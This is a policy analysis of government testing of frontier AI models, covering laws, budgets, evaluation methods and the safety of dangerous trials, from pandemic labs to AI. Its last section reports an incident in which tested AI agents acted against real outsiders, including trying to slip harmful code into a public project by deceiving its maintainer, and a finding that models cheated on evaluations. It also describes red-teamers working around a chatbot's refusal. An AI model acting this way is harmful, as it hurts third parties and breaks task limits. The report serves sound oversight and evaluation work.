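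Under the executive order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public one. The order leaves the level of access to negotiation but calls for protecting the developer's secrets. It also states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

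The Congressional Research Service says this could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. Still, an American developer has more reason to cooperate with Washington than with London. In the same analysis, the Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows its government can do this may hesitate to refuse a voluntary test.

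Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make testing compulsory. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, or before deploying a substantially modified version, and share information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

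In mid-November, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It has several rivals:

- The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits and reports of incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has been rewriting the bill. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November but, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), had not released its text a week later.
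- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have government and outside testers examine models continuously against NIST standards. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who would leave nuclear and biological weapons to national security experts, and thought outside testers might be suited to studying deception and escapes from test environments. When Cantwell published the framework in October, it had no bill text.
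- Representative Ted Lieu was drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure in late November.
- Two milder proposals would put voluntary testing on a legal footing. One is a June draft from the House Science Committee (2026). The other, a Senate bill that Cantwell co-sponsored with the Republican Todd Young, would establish CAISI in law and have it write voluntary standards.

Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering a watchdog to vet frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The watchdog would be based on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

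Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Supporters of compulsory testing can therefore expect more hearings and votes. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless Trump changes his mind about compulsory clearance, such a law would need many Republican votes.

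### What the European Union can demand

The European Union can already compel access to general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act has applied to developers of new models of this kind since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and, if these aren't enough to establish whether a developer complies, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a Europe-wide risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

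The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can ask for access through the interface customers use or through deeper technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

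These powers don't provide for routine testing before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the European market, and it leaves developers of the most powerful models to run their own evaluations. The Commission can therefore insist on deeper access than AISI can, but usually only later. It has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use it.

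In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission. They want developers to test every frontier model before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating a new institution that could set standards and verify that developers meet them.

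The statement is not binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign. The American and Chinese governments have the most direct authority over the leading developers, so the signatories would have to rely mainly on their power to keep a model out of their own markets. This is a weak threat from a single small country, because a developer could do without its customers, but a developer would find it harder to ignore all the signatories together.

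### Whether to compel

Voluntary access can sometimes last because refusing looks bad. Suppose everyone knows that developers can submit their models to AISI. Those with the safest models do so, and customers become suspicious of the rest. The next safest then submit theirs to escape suspicion, and so on until only those with the least safe models refuse. Economists call this unravelling. It stops working when a developer has an innocent reason to refuse. In September 2026, a developer could cite a request from its own government as its reason, so nobody could infer from its refusal that the model was dangerous.

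A legal duty to give access would remove developers' choice, but only within the reach of the government that imposes it. If Britain had already had such a law, the White House's request would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to defy Washington, break British law, or keep their new models out of Britain. The last option would probably have harmed them least. Compulsion would therefore help the United States most, because these developers are based there, and the European Union somewhat, because its market is expensive to leave. AISI would gain less from it than its lack of legal powers suggests, and an agreement between the British and American governments might protect its work better than an Act of Parliament.

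Compulsion doesn't guarantee deep access either. A developer could satisfy a loosely worded law by giving the tester a customer account. The American AI Security Act would also require training information, and the Commission can ask for source code, but somebody still has to prepare a version with its safeguards off, explain the developer's tools and say which results look odd. An engineer who wants the test to succeed will do this better than one whose lawyers have told him to hand over the minimum. A law can require a basic level of access and leave room for agreements that go further. When all access depends on goodwill, the tester's need to stay on good terms with the companies it tests is also a danger, and a law would reduce that need.

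Secrecy is a problem under both systems. Developers share more if they trust the tester to keep quiet, and governments won't publish questions about weapons. But the argument for a designated experimenter is that a whole industry can use its results. If the NSA tells one developer about a weakness and classifies the finding, the others may have to discover it for themselves. Under the executive order, the agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could mean sharing a great deal or almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service warns that deep access also creates a new target, because sensitive details of many companies' models would accumulate in government systems.

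Compulsory review before release can also cause delay. In the defect example from the first section, there is a 0.02 chance of a serious fault and a 0.6 chance that the test finds it, so a 30-day review prevents the harm with probability 0.012. If the model would otherwise have been in use, the review is worthwhile only when the harm is at least as bad as losing 30/0.012 = 2,500 days of the model's benefits. A fault that would let criminals shut down hospitals across a country may easily be that bad. But if a second month raised the chance of detection only from 0.6 to 0.7, the harm would have to equal 15,000 days of benefits to justify the extra time. The case for review is much stronger if the government can test while the developer is still making its own final checks, because the review then delays release little or not at all.

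The American AI Security Act limits the delay by letting the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects developers from an agency that never decides, but it also means that an overloaded agency would let models through unexamined, perhaps when several developers released new ones together. A developer might gain by answering questions slowly, unless the review period began only once the agency had everything it needed. American merger law deals with a similar problem. When officials ask for more information, the waiting period is extended until 30 days after the companies have supplied it. Even a full 60 days would help the NSA only if it had enough skilled people and computing power to finish the work.

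## Staff, computing power and the pace of testing

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, while CAISI receives about $10 million. Both test models from companies that spend billions. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a small public body can still do useful work. But it has to hire people whom developers would pay much more, and it has to keep replacing tests that have become too easy for the models.

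### What the work requires

A tester mainly needs people. It needs chemists to judge whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work, security specialists to judge whether its hacking would succeed outside a test, and engineers to connect the model to the tools it needs and work out how to get the best performance from it. The tester also recruits people to attempt the same tasks as the model, which provides a human baseline for interpreting the model's score. Solving 60% of a set of problems is more alarming if experts solve 40% than if students solve 90%.

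A borrowed model usually runs on the developer's processors, but the tester still needs computers for the model to act on, such as the machines in a simulated company network. Tests that involve military or intelligence secrets also need guarded rooms, separate networks and staff with security clearances.

### Budgets, staff and pay

AISI's £66 million figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, which adds that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, presumably for several years. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), estimates that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much as AISI, which is roughly consistent with the £66 million figure. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million. The size of the increase depends on how many years the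 money covers. The staff figure comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), which also says that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

CAISI, now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller than AISI. Members of the House of Representatives put its share of the 2026 budget at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan from a government modernisation fund raised this to about $15 million, and that AISI had more than three times as many staff.

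In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asks Congress for an extra $16 million for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million. A later presentation, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the total as $28 million. The increase would pay for 34 new posts, most of them for specialists on $143,913 or $169,279 a year, though NIST expects these posts to provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff in the first year. Less than a third of the increase would go on pay and benefits, and much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and utilities.

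According to AISI's job advertisements, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Leading developers have advertised research posts at $300,000 or more, excluding shares. Despite the lower pay, AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Only 38 worked in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission wants 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does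 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the planned numbers inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, more than 8,000 times AISI's annual budget, but this ratio is a poor guide to whether AISI can do its job. Most of the money buys data centres that will serve customers for years. Developers also have to pay for training runs that fail, which AISI doesn't because it borrows the finished model. It would be fairer to compare AISI's budget with what developers spend on testing their own models, but they seldom publish that figure separately. AISI's budget also funds outside research on making AI systems safe, so not all of it goes to testing.

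### One evaluation from start to finish

The tester does much of the work before the model arrives, deciding which dangers to look for, preparing the tasks and settling what result would justify a warning. Once the tester has access, engineers connect the model to software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes. A mistake here can make a capable model look weak. For example, the model may fail a task because someone set up the file system badly and it can't open a file.

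Testers run automated question sets first because these can take only hours. They then give the model longer tasks, which it carries out on its own inside an isolated set of machines. The model has to attempt each task several times because it may succeed once and fail the next time.

Other staff try to defeat the model's safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI's London offices trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they turned to their own algorithm. According to a CAISI announcement, the agency can also call on specialists from other agencies for its tests through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

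The tester then has to read at least some of the records to see whether a failure was due to a refusal or a fault in the test, and whether a success was genuine. The developer needs to hear about serious problems while there is still time to fix them. A full report to the government can come later, and a public one after that.

Suppose six specialists spend four weeks on all this, which just fits the 30 days that the American executive order allows. At the average of NIST's two specialist salaries, plus benefits at the rate in its budget request, their time would cost about $99,000. Model use is harder to price. AISI has given models up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word) for one attempt at a long hacking task. At that limit, ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks would use 20 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed average of $2 per million.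 The evaluation would cost about $140,000 in total, excluding premises and the cost of building the tests.

NIST's plans imply a far higher figure of $4 million for each additional report, because the extra $16 million would raise the number of evaluation reports it publishes in 2027 from four to eight. The figure is higher mainly because CAISI has not published most of its more than 40 evaluations, and because the money also pays for research and new tests. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so the number of published reports is now a poor measure of how much work it does.

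### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model could carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. Earlier tests mostly examined single skills, such as finding one flaw in a program. In a real attack, each step supplies the password or access needed for the next, and a model that is good at every step may still lose track of the whole attack. The Last Ones has 32 steps, from searching the network to taking control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but this baseline is uncertain, since its first estimate was 14.

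Counting steps lets AISI measure progress before any model reaches the end. In March 2026, it compared models released over the previous 18 months, giving each 10 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. A tester limited to 10 million tokens would therefore have underestimated what an attacker using more could do with the same model.

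In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AISI simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A long chain can quickly go from impossible to routine, even if the model improves gradually. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish the chain in 3% of attempts. At 96% per step it will finish 27% of the time, and at 98%, more than half the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again, but the calculation shows why a low score on the whole attack gives little reassurance about the next model.

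With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. The change from no model finishing to several successes is stronger evidence of improvement. But the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so it can't show how the same attack would fare against a well-protected company.

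### When a test wears out

Once most attempts succeed, a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR, an independent evaluator in California, has reached this point with a much broader set of tasks. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take a person more than eight hours. By May, it was warning that measurements beyond 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. METR could say that Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, but not whether the true figure was 20 or 60. At the beginning of September, its public tracker had no replacement for the set.

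Longer tests are expensive because people also have to attempt them to provide a human baseline. If three experts at $150 an hour each spend 20 hours on a task, its baseline costs $9,000. For a task that takes a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, the baseline costs $72,000 and takes a month to produce. Thirty such tasks would cost more than $2 million, a fifth of CAISI's appropriation, and they too might soon be too easy for newer models. A tester can save money by estimating the human time instead of measuring it, although the revision from 14 to 20 hours for The Last Ones shows how rough such estimates are. The tester could also make old tests harder, for instance by adding defenders to the simulated network.

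New tests are still appearing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the AI company Scale, in partnership with CAISI, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's risks. DualChem covers a different danger from METR's tasks, so it can't replace them.

The time available to act on a result is also short. According to the AI Security Institute, two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. A tester that takes two months to report a dangerous ability in a closed model may use up between a quarter and half of the time before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

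### What happens if releases double

Suppose a public body has two teams, each evaluation occupies one team for four weeks, and each team spends up to 44 weeks a year on evaluations. The body can then evaluate 22 models a year. If developers release 18 models that need testing, it can test them all and still have some time to improve its tests.

Even if the testing teams have enough time over the year, several models may arrive together. If three arrive in the same week, the third has to wait four weeks for a free team and gets its result after eight, missing a 30-day deadline. This is a realistic problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on the same day in September 2026. Security problems can cause further delays, because a developer or tester may have to halt an evaluation until it is safe to continue.

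If releases double to 36 a year, the body will fall 14 evaluations behind in the first year. A model that joined the queue at the end of that year would wait more than seven months, and its developer might replace it before it was tested. The table shows how much different remedies would help.

| Change | Models to test each year | Capacity | Left over each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 22 | 14 |
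| Each evaluation takes three weeks | 36 | 29 | 7 |
| Another institute tests a third of the models | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| Both of these | 24 | 29 | 0 |
| Two more teams | 36 | 44 | 0 |

The body would probably skip the less important models rather than let a queue build up. This works if it can guess which models are important. It could still miss an unexpected ability in a model from a small developer, or in an update that looked minor.

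At NIST's salaries, two more teams of six would cost about $2.6 million a year. If the body had to pay three times as much to attract them, the cost would be about $7.7 million, still less than half the increase NIST has requested. In this example, civil service pay scales and the shortage of specialists are a greater obstacle than the total cost.

### Ways to do more with the same staff

National institutes can share tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, and many belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If one institute builds a test of hacking and another builds a test of biological knowledge, each can use both. Dividing up the models saves more work, but fewer institutes then test each model, so they are more likely to miss a fault. If one test finds a fault with probability 0.6, as in the defect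 example, adding a second independent test raises the probability of finding it to 0.84.

Sharing also depends on what governments allow. Ten countries can't share a test that contains nuclear secrets, and the White House's request in September showed that access can depend on a tester's nationality. CAISI and AISI already have an agreement to share research and testing. But Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI, and none to CAISI, in the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with three of their models. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities, because its findings may have been classified or reported privately to the developers.

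Shared software has fewer drawbacks. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's free program for running evaluations. With it, a tester can write a task once, run it on different models and repeat another tester's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that shared software also lowers costs for new testing firms. But it can't supply a virologist's judgement or create a harder task, and an error in a widely used program could affect many testers at once.

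Contractors can provide skills that a public body needs only occasionally, and they may be able to pay salaries that the civil service can't. NIST's request includes about $3 million more for research and development contracts. The public body still needs enough expertise to judge the contractor's tests, and it has to check whether the contractor also works for the developers.

Secondments bring in expertise for a year or two. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit people who could earn more in the private sector, and suggested "tours of duty", as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. A specialist who stays for two years and needs six months to learn the work spends a quarter of the stay in training. Permanent staff have to pass on what earlier visitors learned, which is harder without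 stable leadership. CAISI has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. The European Commission can get outside advice without hiring. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Britain launched Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in 2025. Researchers can use a machine like this to study open-weight models in depth, but it is little help with a closed model if they don't have the weights. Developers can donate the use of their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a separate British biosecurity laboratory. That is about three times AISI's annual budget, though supplying the credits may cost the companies much less. A tester that relied on such gifts would depend even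 more on the companies it tests.

### Whether a public body can keep up

Public budgets are prepared far in advance. In June 2026, NIST was already preparing its request for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates, it will grow sixteenfold in those 16 months. Nobody can specify in a budget request which tests such models will need. Pessimists conclude that government testers will always be behind, both in the dangers they test for and in the methods they use.

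The usual reply is that a tester doesn't have to match the developer's spending. A crash laboratory can test every maker's cars without being able to design one. Likewise, AISI needs only one simulated network to test models from any number of companies. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. He considers $100 million a year closer to its real needs, but even that is tiny compared with what developers invest.

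The reply is convincing about money, but an AI tester, unlike a crash laboratory, has to design harder tests every few months as the models improve, and for that it needs people who understand the newest models. Slow testing is still much better than none if the result remains useful, as in the bandit model in the second section. A public body could focus on the dangers that matter most and that firms have least reason to investigate. It would also need a budget it can move between staff, contractors and computing during the year, and permission to pay specialists outside the normal civil service scales.

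## Keeping the trial itself from doing harm

A public body with enough staff, money and access can still cause an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took action against real people and organisations on the open internet. Virus laboratories and reactor engineers have had decades longer to learn how to contain a dangerous trial, yet they have had worse accidents. Running such trials at one site leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, but it makes safety at that site more important.

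### One site or ten

If a trial has a 1% chance of causing an accident and ten firms each run it, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If one body runs it once for all of them, the chance is 1%. This reduction comes entirely from not duplicating the trial, so a body that runs ten different trials with a 1% risk each still faces a risk of about 9.6%. It can lower that risk by containing the trials better than the firms would have. If special equipment and practised staff cut the risk of each trial to 0.2%, the risk across ten trials is about 2%.

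An accident at a central site may do more harm than one at a single firm, because the most dangerous material is there. If it does ten times as much harm, one central trial has the same expected harm as ten separate trials. If it does more, the separate trials are safer.

The site also becomes a single point of failure, because an accident that closes it stops all testing until it reopens. If the industry had ten laboratories, the other nine could carry on. A body that uses one design also repeats any flaw in it, such as a faulty valve, in every trial, while ten firms with ten designs are unlikely to share the same flaw.

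Better containment increases the amount of testing that is worth doing. In the bandit example, a public body should stop testing earlier than self-interested firms would if each year of testing causes expected harm to outsiders of more than 4.5 times one firm's annual safe income. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, an accident that costs 450 times that income reaches the limit. If the body cuts the chance to 0.1%, an accident would have to cost 4,500 times that income to reach it.

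### Two laboratories for smallpox

In the mid-1970s, dozens of laboratories held live smallpox virus. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease, and she died that September. Her mother caught it from her and recovered. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Official investigators thought the virus had travelled through an air duct, but nobody has proved it. Before the outbreak, the World Health Organization had told the laboratory to wind down its smallpox work.

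Parker's death made other laboratories more willing to give up their stocks. By 1984, only two still declared any, one at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994. A WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the live virus, and WHO teams inspect both laboratories, normally every two years. Under WHO rules, no other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material.

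The member states of the WHO have agreed in principle to destroy the stocks, but have repeatedly postponed doing so. Supporters of keeping them argue that scientists need the live virus to check whether new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests work against it. Opponents reply that the stocks are now one of the most likely sources of an outbreak, and that few people under 50 have had the vaccine. For each proposal, the committee has to decide whether the research could use a related, less dangerous virus instead. Any designated experimenter could usefully apply the same test, since replacing a dangerous trial with a harmless one avoids the risk.

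The WHO can inspect the two laboratories and object to their research, but they belong to two governments and it can't close either of them. It also relies on others to declare any smallpox they hold. In 2014, staff clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, and two contained live virus. In 2018, Canadian researchers described how they had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company, so guarding the two laboratories' stocks gives less protection than it did in 1984.

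A second laboratory lets the work continue if an accident or political decision closes the first, but it also adds a place from which the virus could escape. In 2019, a gas explosion during repairs damaged a building at Vector. The Russian authorities reported that no virus had escaped, and the laboratory in Atlanta could have continued the research if Vector had closed.

### The drain at Pirbright

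The Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright, in southern England, housed the world reference laboratory for foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious illness of cattle, sheep and pigs. Merial, a commercial vaccine maker, shared the site. On 3 August 2007, officials confirmed the disease in cattle on a farm a few kilometres away. The strain came from a British outbreak in 1967 and no longer circulated among farm animals. Both the institute and Merial had been working with it.

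The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out the most likely route in its *Final Report on Potential Breaches of Biosecurity at the Pirbright Site 2007*. Waste water was first treated with chemicals inside the buildings, then ran through a shared drain to a plant that used caustic soda to kill any remaining virus. The drain could therefore contain live virus, but it had cracks, tree roots had broken into it, and some manholes didn't seal. After heavy rain in July, contaminated water probably rose into the surrounding soil. Lorries from a building project on the site then probably carried the mud along a road past the farm.

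Investigators couldn't establish which of the two organisations had released the virus, because both used the drain. Merial is the more likely source because it had grown thousands of litres of the virus, while the institute had grown a few millilitres.

The disease reached eight farms. After the first two, a month passed without a new case, and the government lifted its restrictions on 8 September. Four days later it confirmed a third infected farm. Iain Anderson's official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008), put the cost at about £47 million to the government and £100 million to the livestock industry. In 2007 the authorities banned the movement of livestock across the country as soon as they confirmed the first case. In the 2001 outbreak, the disease had spread for weeks before anyone noticed, and the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals.

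The biologist Brian Spratt, who led a separate review, found that people at Pirbright had worried about the old drain for several years. The institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing it, but nobody had provided the money. Defra licensed and inspected the laboratories and was also a major customer of the institute. If its inspectors had insisted on a new drain, Defra might have had to help pay for it. Another review, by Bill Callaghan, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over regulating animal diseases in laboratories, and the government agreed.

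Britain's main diagnostic laboratory for foot-and-mouth, which tested samples from suspect farms, was also at Pirbright, the site that had probably released the virus. If investigators had closed the whole site, Britain would have lost that laboratory in the middle of an outbreak.

### Blowing up a reactor in the desert

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States relied on distance instead of walls for safety. In the early 1950s, they wanted to know what would happen if a water-cooled reactor ran out of control. Many specialists expected boiling in the core to make a reactor unstable, but Samuel Untermyer, an Argonne engineer, thought boiling should shut the reaction down. Water keeps the chain reaction going by slowing neutrons, and steam slows them much less.

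Argonne built a small reactor called BORAX-I in the open at a testing station in the Idaho desert, and its engineers operated it from half a mile away. In 1953 and 1954 they repeatedly pulled out control rods, which absorb neutrons, to make the power surge. Each time, steam formed and the reaction died down as Untermyer had predicted.

On 22 July 1954 the experimenters ejected the central rod to destroy the reactor. They expected to melt a few fuel plates. This time the power rose too fast for the steam to stop it, and much of the core melted. An explosion burst the reactor tank and threw the roughly one-ton control mechanism some 30 feet into the air. Radioactive debris contaminated about two acres, which workers later covered with gravel. The explosion injured nobody.

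The result was more severe than the engineers predicted, even though they had many milder tests to go on. The desert still protected people because its protection didn't depend on the prediction. A shield designed to withstand a few melted plates might well have failed.

A remote site can protect the neighbours, but it doesn't protect the staff. In January 1961, a worker on top of an Army reactor at the same station lifted its central control rod too far by hand, and the explosion killed all three men there. Distance also does little to contain a virus that can travel in an infected worker, and nothing to contain software with an internet connection.

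### Who judges the danger of a collider

Everyone agreed that the virus at Pirbright was dangerous, but CERN's own physicists saw no danger in its Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energy. CERN still had to answer critics who feared that the collider might destroy the Earth by creating microscopic black holes that might grow, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched.

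CERN published safety reviews of the Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, most of whom worked at CERN, wrote the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, and a committee of outside scientists that advises CERN endorsed it. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, many with more energy than the collider can produce. The Earth has survived these collisions, which Ellis and colleagues calculated were equivalent to running the collider's lifetime programme about 100,000 times.

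The cosmic-ray argument has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps most of the ray's speed and might pass through the Earth before it could do damage, whereas two beams colliding head-on can create something slow enough to stay. In *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano closed this gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, astronomers would not see white dwarfs and neutron stars as old as the ones they do. This evidence also avoids a weakness in relying on the Earth's survival, since nobody would be left to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

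The physicist Adrian Kent had criticised the standard of proof earlier, in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). One study had put the chance of a strangelet disaster below 2 in 100 million and described this as reassuring. Kent multiplied that bound by the world's six billion people and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. He thought the actual risk was probably far lower, but argued that the bound alone didn't justify going ahead. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk beforehand, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

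Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made a more general criticism in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument itself is wrong may matter more than the number. In symbols, with X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report argues that the risk is one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. If the risk would be one in 10,000 when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues pointed out that journals retract papers often enough that no single argument should be treated as certain.

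Physicists can answer that the cosmic-ray argument depends much less on untested theory than an ordinary calculation does, because cosmic rays already cause similar collisions in nature. They also have several arguments. Most theorists expect that any microscopic black hole would evaporate immediately, and the argument from dense stars works even if they are wrong. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This is a strong case for the collider, which produced its first collisions in 2009. Kent's complaint about procedure still applies, because CERN chose most of the people who assessed its machine. Opponents sued in Hawaii, but the court decided in 2008 that it had no jurisdiction and did not rule on the physics.

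Testers of AI agents have no natural record, comparable to cosmic rays, of what happens when a new model with its filters off gets an internet connection. They have to rely on their barriers and on their own judgement of how the model will behave.

### AISI's test of July 2026

In the test that went wrong, AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at a hacking challenge by agents built on seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had also given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools and partly because a real attacker would have it.

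In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, and in one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents used material that an earlier agent had left online. The accident arithmetic depends on the assumption that one trial can't make the next more dangerous, but in this test it could.

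On 28 July, the security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. But the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July, so it may have continued for three days before anyone noticed. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them. None of them broke out of AISI's isolated machines or attacked its other systems.

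AISI named several causes. The agents pursued the task persistently and tried routes that nobody had intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to finish without going outside the test, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. AISI's general security monitoring caught them, but the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

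On 21 July, four days before the trouble began, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than acting against strangers, but the finding was a warning because it showed that agents would leave the intended route if another one worked.

It is unclear whether the agents mistook the outside world for part of the exercise, and AISI called its early evidence mixed. Business Standard reports that Anthropic stressed that the conditions were permissive and unlike those of any model it sells. That is true, and a reason not to assume that ordinary users will see the same behaviour. It doesn't excuse the test design, because a tester who disables the filters has to supply other barriers.

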